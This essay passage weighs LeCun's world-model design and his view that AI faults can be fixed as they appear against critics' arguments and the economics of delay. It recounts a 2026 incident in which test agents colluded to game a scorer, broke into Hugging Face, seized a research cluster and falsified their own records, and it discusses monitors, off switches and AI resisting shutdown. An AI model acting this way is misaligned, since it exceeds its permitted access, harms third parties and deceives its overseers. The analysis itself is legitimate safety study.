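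LeCun intends the friendlier drives to balance the selfish ones, but he does not explain how to build them. Byrnes tried to fill in the details. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether people nearby are happy, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the scores, and the designers would then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

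Byrnes imagines a robot with this network strapping people to beds and giving them an endless supply of heroin, while they deliriously thank it. The robot has company, praise and happy people, and nobody is in pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot would avoid every plan of this kind, though he does not say that it would necessarily do this. He knows that heroin would feel good but does not seek it out, and a machine might be similar.

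In a milder example, the robot likes watching films of happy people and starts to edit its own. It finds that certain odd textures make a film extremely pleasing, because the frozen network mistakenly gives them very high scores. The critic can also make mistakes when it estimates the cost of plans unlike any it has seen. A machine able to invent new technology would consider many such plans, so its judgement would be least reliable where its actions could do the most harm.

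Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. His criticism also applies less to a chemical plant controller, which has sensors for temperature and pressure and does not need to understand happiness, than to the machines LeCun's paper is about. Those machines may eventually match people, and they would need to deal with human interests that no sensor can measure.

Another difficulty is that LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be fixed. In 2019 he had counted on people being able to amend a machine's objectives, but in 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to keep the machine from drifting into bad behaviour. Blocking all external changes would stop a hacker from weakening a good guardrail, but it would also stop the owner from repairing a bad one. LeCun may mean only that the cost stays fixed while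 the machine is in use, and that engineers can correct it in the next version. Even then, people would need to be able to switch off the old version, whose costs may give it a reason to resist.

He could rely on the critic, where Dawid and LeCun expect norms to have their influence, but the critic mainly predicts the intrinsic cost. If a robot learns not to steal only because theft leads to scolding, which its intrinsic cost penalises, it has no reason not to steal when it predicts that nobody will find out.

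In July 2025 LeCun said that his design would be "safe by construction", but he conceded that working out objectives and guardrails that keep it from doing dangerous things is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. At best, the design ensures that the machine pursues the objectives it has been given. A machine can do that and still be dangerous, like the robot in Stuart Russell's example, which resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

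Byrnes is also fairly hopeful that a solution exists, since human brains sometimes produce kind people, but he thinks kindness may depend on growing up with a human body among other humans, which would be hard to arrange for a machine. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to his post, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections. Byrnes rejects the idea that motives are one detail among many. He compares LeCun's project to using bioengineering to create a new intelligent species, and thinks anyone doing that should stop all other work until they know how to make the species care about people or stay under control. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, which he revised in January 2026, he still calls the problem of giving an AI the motives its designers intended "the lion's share" of the technical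 work on safety.

### Reading the plan before the machine acts

The design does have one substantial advantage, explained in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022). The machine plans explicitly, so people who could interpret its predicted states could see what it was about to do. An engineer or another program could look for a state with the pan above the child's head and cancel the plan. An LLM can also write out a plan, but it may then do something else.

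How much this helps depends on how well people can interpret the representations. Vendrov thought existing methods of interpreting neural networks would probably be good enough. One commenter on his post thought interpreting the representations would be extraordinarily hard, but that other approaches to AI would make interpretation even harder. Vendrov also mentioned that a powerful enough machine could learn how the checks work and plan around them.

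He also doubts that the parts would stay as separate as they look in a diagram. If engineers train them together, the world model might learn to steer the actor towards certain choices as well as to predict accurately. Inspectors who assumed its predictions were neutral would then miss part of how the decision was made. The paper does not specify the guardrail costs or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

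For these reasons Vendrov expects engineers to discover whether such a machine is safe mainly by testing it as a whole, in simulations and under deliberate attack, as they do with self-driving cars. Much would also depend on its operators, who decide how much power it has, how far ahead it may plan and how carefully to check its plans. He cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each additional "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much. If so, going from 99% to 99.99% would multiply the cost by 100, and some operators would be tempted to settle for less reliability.

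### Bengio's machine without goals

Bengio also wants to replace today's AI agents with something safer by design, but his system would have no goals. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. Researchers could consult it, and it could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before each action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the agent could proceed only if that probability was low enough.

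LeCun and Bengio argued in February 2026 about whether useful AI systems need objectives. LeCun insisted that they do, while Bengio defended Scientist AI, his non-agentic system. LeCun is clearly right about household robots, since a machine that only answers questions cannot do chores. Bengio also plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, so he assumes that agents will exist. But someone looking for a new drug or an error in a proof may need only a good answer, which a machine can give without pursuing any goal in the world.

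A question-answering system can also easily become an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to make him rich, have a program carry it out, and ask again. Scientist AI would therefore have to refuse such questions, or its owners would have to stop people from using it this way.

The two designs are more alike than the argument suggests. Both keep knowledge of the world separate from the choice of actions, and both predict what an action will do before it is taken. In 2023, a commenter on Byrnes's post proposed that the world model in LeCun's machine could be a type of network that Bengio favours.

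They differ more in how they treat uncertainty. Bengio's guardrail needs a probability of harm. LeCun thinks such probabilities can't feasibly be calculated for video, so Dawid and LeCun propose models that instead assign each possible outcome an energy, which is lower the better the outcome fits the situation. A robot could tell from these energies that the child is more likely to sit still than to crawl into its path, but not whether the chance of her crawling is 5% or 0.05%. With a guardrail cost of 100, it should wait if the chance is 5% and go ahead if it is 0.05%.

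### What LeCun and others have built

The best evidence that part of the design works comes from V-JEPA 2, a world model Meta released in June 2025. LeCun's colleagues used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Given a picture of the desired result, the model planned movements to achieve it, and the arms picked up objects and put them down elsewhere. Nobody had trained it for those tasks or rewarded it for succeeding.

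That is LeCun's planning loop with a simple task cost. In the summary that Language Log reproduces, the model's other headline results concern understanding. For example, it correctly identified the action in 77.3% of clips on one test and set a record for predicting what people in a kitchen would do next. None of these results measures whether a robot keeps to a guardrail. The world model may also not yet be reliable enough to support a guardrail. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models still brittle.

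Other researchers have tested safety costs in world models of a different type. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), an agent learns a world model from its past experience, with separate predictions of reward and danger. Before each action, it predicts the outcomes of several possible action sequences and weighs the reward against the safety cost. The agent brought the safety cost close to zero on several simulated tasks. This supports LeCun's belief that a planner can take safety into account, but the simulator signaled exactly when the agent had done something unsafe, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to work out for itself.

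LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has the money to develop the design further. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, investors valued the company at $3.5 billion in March 2026, before their investment, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned them not to expect a product in three months or revenue in six. AMI Labs had about a dozen researchers then and planned to have 50 within six months. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) lists factories, robots, wearable devices and health care among the company's intended markets, chosen because reliability and safety are especially important there. AMI Labs' first partner is Nabla, a French health technology company that wants to use world models to simulate complex clinical work and reduce the mental load on staff.

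In September, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said at a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). In March, LeBrun said that AMI would release much of its code, which would let outsiders test the guardrails.

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that such tests report how far ahead the machine plans, how often it replans, how much time it has to do so, and how large a safety margin is left when it acts. They should also report what it does when no plan satisfies the guardrail, because switching off can be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a pan of boiling soup and a child is at its feet.

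## Whether safety can be learned by fixing faults as they appear

LeCun does not think anyone has to solve these problems before building human-level AI. At the Meta event in Paris in June 2023, he said that asking how to make such AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, when nobody could have answered because nobody had built one. Taylor quotes him as saying that turbojets nevertheless became "incredibly reliable and safe". In the 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun had already accepted that mistakes would happen, as they do with any new technology, and gave the example of early jetliners that lost their wings.

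### What the turbojet comparison assumes

The history of jets largely supports him. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing the cause, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. The British government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Designers of later jets learned from this, and flying became extremely safe.

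For AI to become safe in the same way, four things have to be true:

1. The first failures come early and do limited damage.
2. People notice them.
3. People can correct the fault before it does much more damage.
4. The builders have good reason to correct it.

All of this was true of the Comet, although the first fix failed. It is also true of many faults in AI. In 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google's photo service had labelled him and a friend as gorillas. He complained in public, and Google soon stopped the service from using that label.

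A system with little power tends to do limited damage. But some faults, like the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, appear only when a system has the opportunity to do serious harm. If the first such opportunity is large, the first failure will also be large.

A plane crash is obvious, but an applicant rejected by hiring software seldom learns why. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and act differently, which an aircraft wing can't do.

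Correcting a fault can be easier in AI than in aviation, because a company that runs its own model can change it for every user at once. It is much harder with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the faulty copies. And if someone uses an AI system to create a disease, correcting the system will not stop the disease from spreading.

A company's incentive to correct a fault depends on whom the fault harms. Airlines lose passengers when aircraft crash, but an AI developer has less to lose when its product benefits its customers and harms other people. When LeCun compared correcting machines to passing laws for companies, he conceded that laws occasionally fail to control corporations and governments, and called that "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". The concession is awkward for his argument because it means that the method he relies on to correct powerful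 entities can fail disastrously.

LeCun is right that nobody could have written a safety manual for jets in 1930, but some of the necessary knowledge existed long before the Comet. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the 19th century, when railway axles kept breaking. Some of the knowledge needed to make AI safe also exists already. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about ten years ago that played a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The fault appeared early, did no harm and became well known, as LeCun's argument requires. But a decade later, reward hacking was one of the main causes of the break-in at Hugging Face.

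### Not building it, or switching it off

LeCun also said in Paris that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people who realise a system isn't safe won't build it. Swoboda and colleagues, who also examined the distraction claim, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence might have goals that conflict with ours, but people would have several chances to stop it. They could decide not to build it, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, or keep it away from weapons of mass destruction. If all that failed, they could shut it down.

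Several well-known people have made versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly from malicious use. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and hardware, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

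Swoboda and colleagues think it would be too late to rely on any of these checkpoints once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on the financial markets, hack into weapons systems that nobody had given it access to, and keep copies of itself in many places. But much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as something far better than people in virtually every domain, including persuasion. If AI systems spend years being good at only some of these things, one of them may try to take control and fail, which would warn people of the danger.

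Their point about dependence applies to much weaker systems. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order drugs and schedule operations, and has dismissed the staff who used to do this. If an engineer suspects a fault, the hospital can still switch the system off, but doing so at once may harm more patients than leaving it on until the evening.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in not building a dangerous system at all. For that to work, developers must recognise the danger beforehand and everyone who could build the system must refrain, both of which are difficult. Models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and their makers understand little of how they work inside. A company that stops may also lose business to one that carries on. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory agreed. Swoboda and colleagues infer that the laboratories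 are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake.

That inference now looks a little too pessimistic. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, during intense competition. But it did so after its agents had broken into another company, and its competitors were free to continue.

### When every failure counts as human error

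LeCun's description of the 2026 incidents as preventable carelessness resembles the Argument from Human Frailty, another argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings such as ignorance, recklessness or greed. Since we already have other reasons to reduce those failings, its proponents conclude that we have little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligence might take over.

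The argument is partly right. A company that teaches its staff to take security alarms seriously is better protected against both criminals and its own AI agents. But Swoboda and colleagues object that it may be impossible to find any disaster that human failings did not cause. They imagine researchers who work independently and do nothing reckless, but whose results together create a serious danger. A defender of the argument could call the failure to coordinate a human error. But then every technological disaster is a human error, since somebody always made the decisions that led to it, and the claim is true but doesn't help anyone prevent the next disaster.

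The argument for fixing faults as they appear is useful only if people can identify which errors matter most, and they may have to study takeover scenarios to find out. For instance, if the danger is that an AI agent will deceive its supervisors, a company needs to know what that deception would look like before it can train anyone to spot it.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. They note that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Engineers were still alive to learn from the Comet crashes, but if a superintelligence does threaten human survival, there may be only one chance to respond correctly.

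### Facebook's objective

In 2019 LeCun and Russell argued about a real case, Russell's example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts from friends over those from publishers. He called the story "unremarkable" because people had noticed bad side effects and taken measures against them, as they do in business and government.

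Russell answered that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had changed the objective only after discovering that it was wrong. He said Facebook's platform was super-powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, even though it was not especially clever. Capable engineers had still given it a bad objective, which LeCun had thought only very foolish people would do.

Both are right about part of the case. Facebook's engineers could correct the objective, and the software did nothing to stop them. But by the time they corrected it, the fault was already affecting a huge number of people. It was also hard to notice, because the company measured success by the number of clicks, which did not reflect bad side effects. More clicks also brought in more advertising money. Russell added that a government can measure pollution and tax it, while changes in what people want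 and believe are much harder to measure.

The correction had its own faults. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that friends and family were likely to comment on and share. Its researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage, according to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021. LeCun could reply that this was another fault to correct. That is reasonable for a news feed, because people can still change a bad objective after it has done harm for years.

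Russell also claimed that "we cannot switch it off", because the platform belonged to a corporation designed to maximise profit. If he meant that nobody could, he exaggerated, since a government could close Facebook. His more modest point is that the people who could most easily switch it off had strong reasons not to. That is a problem for LeCun's off switch even when a machine does not try to protect itself.

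### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is the most thoroughly documented case of AI agents escaping control. It happened while OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent must obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, and each was supposed to work without contact with the others.

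METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, carried out an outside investigation. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company, and obtained about 1,300 records of the agents’ actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

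Many of the tasks were impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system. About 1,200 of them used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the codes, so hundreds of agents started looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They gained access to many of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

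The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the code, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

### How far LeCun's explanation fits

Much of the evidence supports LeCun's complaint to Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". OpenAI had software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the software on the records, it found that the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT users get. In a separate case, OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had set up a test environment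 wrongly and let models reach the public internet.

OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. This makes "horribly designed" seem a little harsh. But the sandbox let agents that were practising hacking reach a shared system connected to the internet, which a more cautious designer would have avoided.

The agents' motives also fit LeCun's view that machines have no built-in wish to survive or dominate. They were trying to pass a test. Some joined experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help other agents, and several ended their own runs this way. An agent with a strong survival instinct would have been unlikely to volunteer.

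His claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is much less convincing. They were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody asked them to contact each other or to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

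LeCun could mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had increasingly rewarded attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the system. It also thinks the agents' habit of communicating grew out of training in which they were allowed to work together. But if "what they've been asked to do" includes anything that training happened to encourage, it covers almost any misbehaviour, which is the same difficulty as with human error. This reading also doesn't address safety researchers' main worry, which is that training will produce aims nobody intended.

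The explanation also leaves out what the agents did as a group. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Another agent stopped after reasoning that its task did not permit it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

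The agents also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained false entries, although the ones investigators found were all small and obvious experiments. The agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, but the false entries would also have misled a person relying on the same record.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they warn that their account may be too charitable as a result.

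### Why both sides can use a preventable failure

OpenAI had several warnings before and during the attack. Most of the dates below come from its own account, but the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
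| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared system and it went down | Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Staff began to stop the tests, and traced the break-in to them the next day |

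The decision to resume testing in July resembles the airline's decision to fly the Comet again in March 1954, because both times people repaired what they could see and carried on before they understood the cause. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents on the message board shut down at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By 19 July other agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

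For LeCun, these details show that ordinary precautions would have been enough, without any scientific breakthrough. Someone could have stopped the test on 27 June, and the monitoring software already existed. Safety researchers can reply that precautions work only if people take them. OpenAI had plenty of money, skilled security staff and a strong commercial interest in avoiding such an embarrassment, yet it still missed repeated warnings.

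The two readings are compatible, and which matters more depends on how bad the worst failure could be. Suppose a company's developers face 20 serious faults a year and have a 95% chance of preventing each one. Their chance of preventing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so in most years at least one gets through, even though every fault was preventable. This is tolerable if the result is a break-in from which the victim recovers, but not if one of the faults could do permanent damage to humanity. LeCun's confidence rests on his belief that none could. He wrote in 2019 that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Nobody designed the attack on Hugging Face, but it was very far from an existential threat.

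Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more pessimistic in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This could happen if later agents learn to conceal their reasoning, because people may then no longer notice failures while they are small. The agents in July wrote out their plans in plain language and did little to disguise their reasoning, which is why OpenAI's monitoring software could recognise the attack afterwards.

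### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have occurred. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training its models to report an impossible task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

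Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. LeCun expects AI to become safe in this way, with one company's accident leading others to look for the same fault. But Anthropic's discovery also means that similar failures had already happened unnoticed.

It is too early to know whether the corrections will last. OpenAI's new rules address the mistakes of that summer, such as the missing monitors and the decision to let a suspicious test continue. Stopping models from cheating is harder, and developers have been trying for a decade. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

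METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have the causes of the worst ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. Aviation has had such a system for decades, and it is a large part of why jets became as safe as LeCun says, but AI does not yet have one. OpenAI agreed to the July investigation voluntarily, chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The agreement also excluded the question of whether the company's new safeguards would work.

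## How each side weighs present gains against possible catastrophe

Nobody can be sure that a safeguard will hold, so anyone deciding how fast to develop AI has to weigh fairly certain benefits against a catastrophe that may never happen. The usual tool is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill 500 people has an expected loss of five lives, the same as an accident certain to kill five.

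People often sort the risks of AI into near-term and long-term ones. Those labels conflate when a harm would occur, how certain it is, and how large it would be. Biased hiring software does harm today and may well still do harm in 30 years, so "near-term" describes it badly. Hinton expects superintelligence in about ten years, before many people will have paid off their mortgages, and few of them would call that the long term. A catastrophe differs from biased software mainly because it is much less certain and would be much larger. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take risks on every timescale seriously but object to extreme positions that present AI as either a saviour or an existential threat.

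### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a government could delay the most advanced AI by a year, and that the delay would forgo medical and other advances that would have saved 1 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by *p*, it saves *p* × 8 billion lives on average, so it is worth its cost only if

*p* × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000,000, which means *p* > 1/8,000

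That is 0.0125 percentage points, so someone who puts the risk at 10% would only need to believe that a year of extra work could lower it to just under 9.99%.

If the delay means that 60 million lives are not saved, the threshold rises to 0.75 percentage points, and the same person would have to believe the much stronger claim that a year could reduce the risk from 10% to 9.25%. But roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so this version assumes that the AI would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived.

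LeCun has called extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, and lists of experts' estimates usually give his figure as below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Even if a year's delay made AI perfectly safe, it would lower the risk by less than the 1 in 8,000 needed to justify it, so LeCun must reject the delay in both versions. Safety researchers who want to change his mind have to argue about his estimate. His conclusion also depends on the benefits being large. If the delay caused 100,000 deaths, the threshold would be 1 in 80,000, and a person who put the risk at exactly 1 in 10,000 should accept any delay that removed more than an eighth of it.

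This calculation leaves out future generations. If we count 100 future people for every person now alive, the threshold for a delay that causes 1 million deaths falls from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 800,000. The calculation also assumes that delay lowers the risk. A pause might raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful competitor catch up, or it might achieve little, as Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have.

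### The benefits that a delay would postpone

LeCun usually illustrates AI's benefits with cars that brake automatically and programs that help doctors read scans, both of which have measured effects. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking. Systems that warned the driver and then braked cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 50%, and the rate of such crashes with injuries by 56%. Many of these early systems relied on radar or lasers rather than learned vision, so AI accounts for only part of the reduction. In 2024 the American road safety agency estimated that requiring automatic brakes on new cars would save at least 360 lives a year.

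In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with help from an AI system. In their 2023 results, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer women will die, because some tumours grow too slowly to kill. But the saving in work is still valuable where radiologists are scarce.

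These are good reasons to want AI, but they hardly count as arguments against a delay. The brakes and the mammogram reader don't need the most advanced models, so a rule that slowed the training of such models would leave both in use. Saving the million lives in the example would require advances that nobody has made yet.

Safety advocates often expect those advances to be very large. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI that compresses a century of scientific progress into a decade. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers the dangers, including misalignment, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström summarises both essays and admires Amodei's openness about risk, but criticises him for insisting on pushing ahead with more capable AI despite it. By September, Amodei had moved some way towards Häggström's position, calling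 for a slower pace.

If Amodei is right about the benefits, each year of delay postpones about ten ordinary years of research. But an AI that could do that much research in a year would also be far more dangerous than one that reads mammograms. LeCun expects slower progress, so on his view there is less to fear from AI in the next few years and less to lose by waiting.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

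In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs AI's economic gains against the risk of extinction. He starts from the value American policymakers place on a year of an average person's life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what the person consumes in a year. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. The expected loss from using it for one more year is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

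Jones says he made up both risk figures. They show how fragile any confident answer is, because experts disagree by much more than the difference between 1% and 2%.

The answer also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the case with a 1% risk, society should stop once a year of life has become worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. Economists often assume instead that money can raise well-being only up to a limit. In one version of that assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

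In a second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculated the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for 10% growth, and for the extreme case of income becoming infinite immediately. He also considered an AI that halves the death rate, which in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the deaths |
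|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (no effective ceiling on well-being) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (ceiling) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (ceiling) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, is almost exactly the limit in the middle row for 10% growth. Longer life changes the result much more than wealth does, because extra years do not lose their value in the model the way extra income does. Both the gain and the possible loss from a catastrophe are then measured in years of life.

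This conflicts with Bengio's 2024 argument that a bet on rapid progress is not worth much if it might double our life expectancy but might also kill everyone or cost us our freedom and democracy. In Jones's model, that bet is worth taking even at a one-in-four risk. Bengio can reply that the model leaves out the loss of freedom and democracy. His better reply is that Jones compares adopting the AI with never having it, while Bengio proposes finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" and using the time to make AI safer. Jones agrees that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall, but he left that option out of his calculations. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After he corrected a coding error in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some of his cases.

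Jones also points out that his method treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than the table allows.

### How much safety is worth buying

Society can also reduce a risk without delaying development. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that development continues and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. For comparison, Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic with a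 death rate of about 0.3%.

How much to spend on reducing the risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of catastrophe over the next ten years, half of which no amount of money can remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He tried a wide range of other assumptions and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of them, even if future generations count for nothing.

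At LeCun's estimated risk of 0.01%, the $100,000 shrinks to $1,000. Under Jones's main assumptions about what money can achieve, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%, and LeCun's figure is far below that. But those assumptions imply that the first spending on safety is very inefficient. The first few billion dollars might pay for the most obvious tests and monitors, which could remove much more risk per dollar than the average. Jones has no data on this, and nobody else has good data.

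### Bostrom's change of emphasis

Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make existential risk an academic subject, and he has argued for caution and for speed at different times. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that safety matters far more than speed, even though he calculates that if people could settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years, far more than the few decades a delay might lose.

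By that reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. But this conclusion depends on valuing the lives of people who may never exist as much as our own. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that those people will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

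Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. Suppose an average person has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

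(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If the average person gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom starts with the choice between now and never, then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In that analysis, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety research moves very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is somewhere in between.

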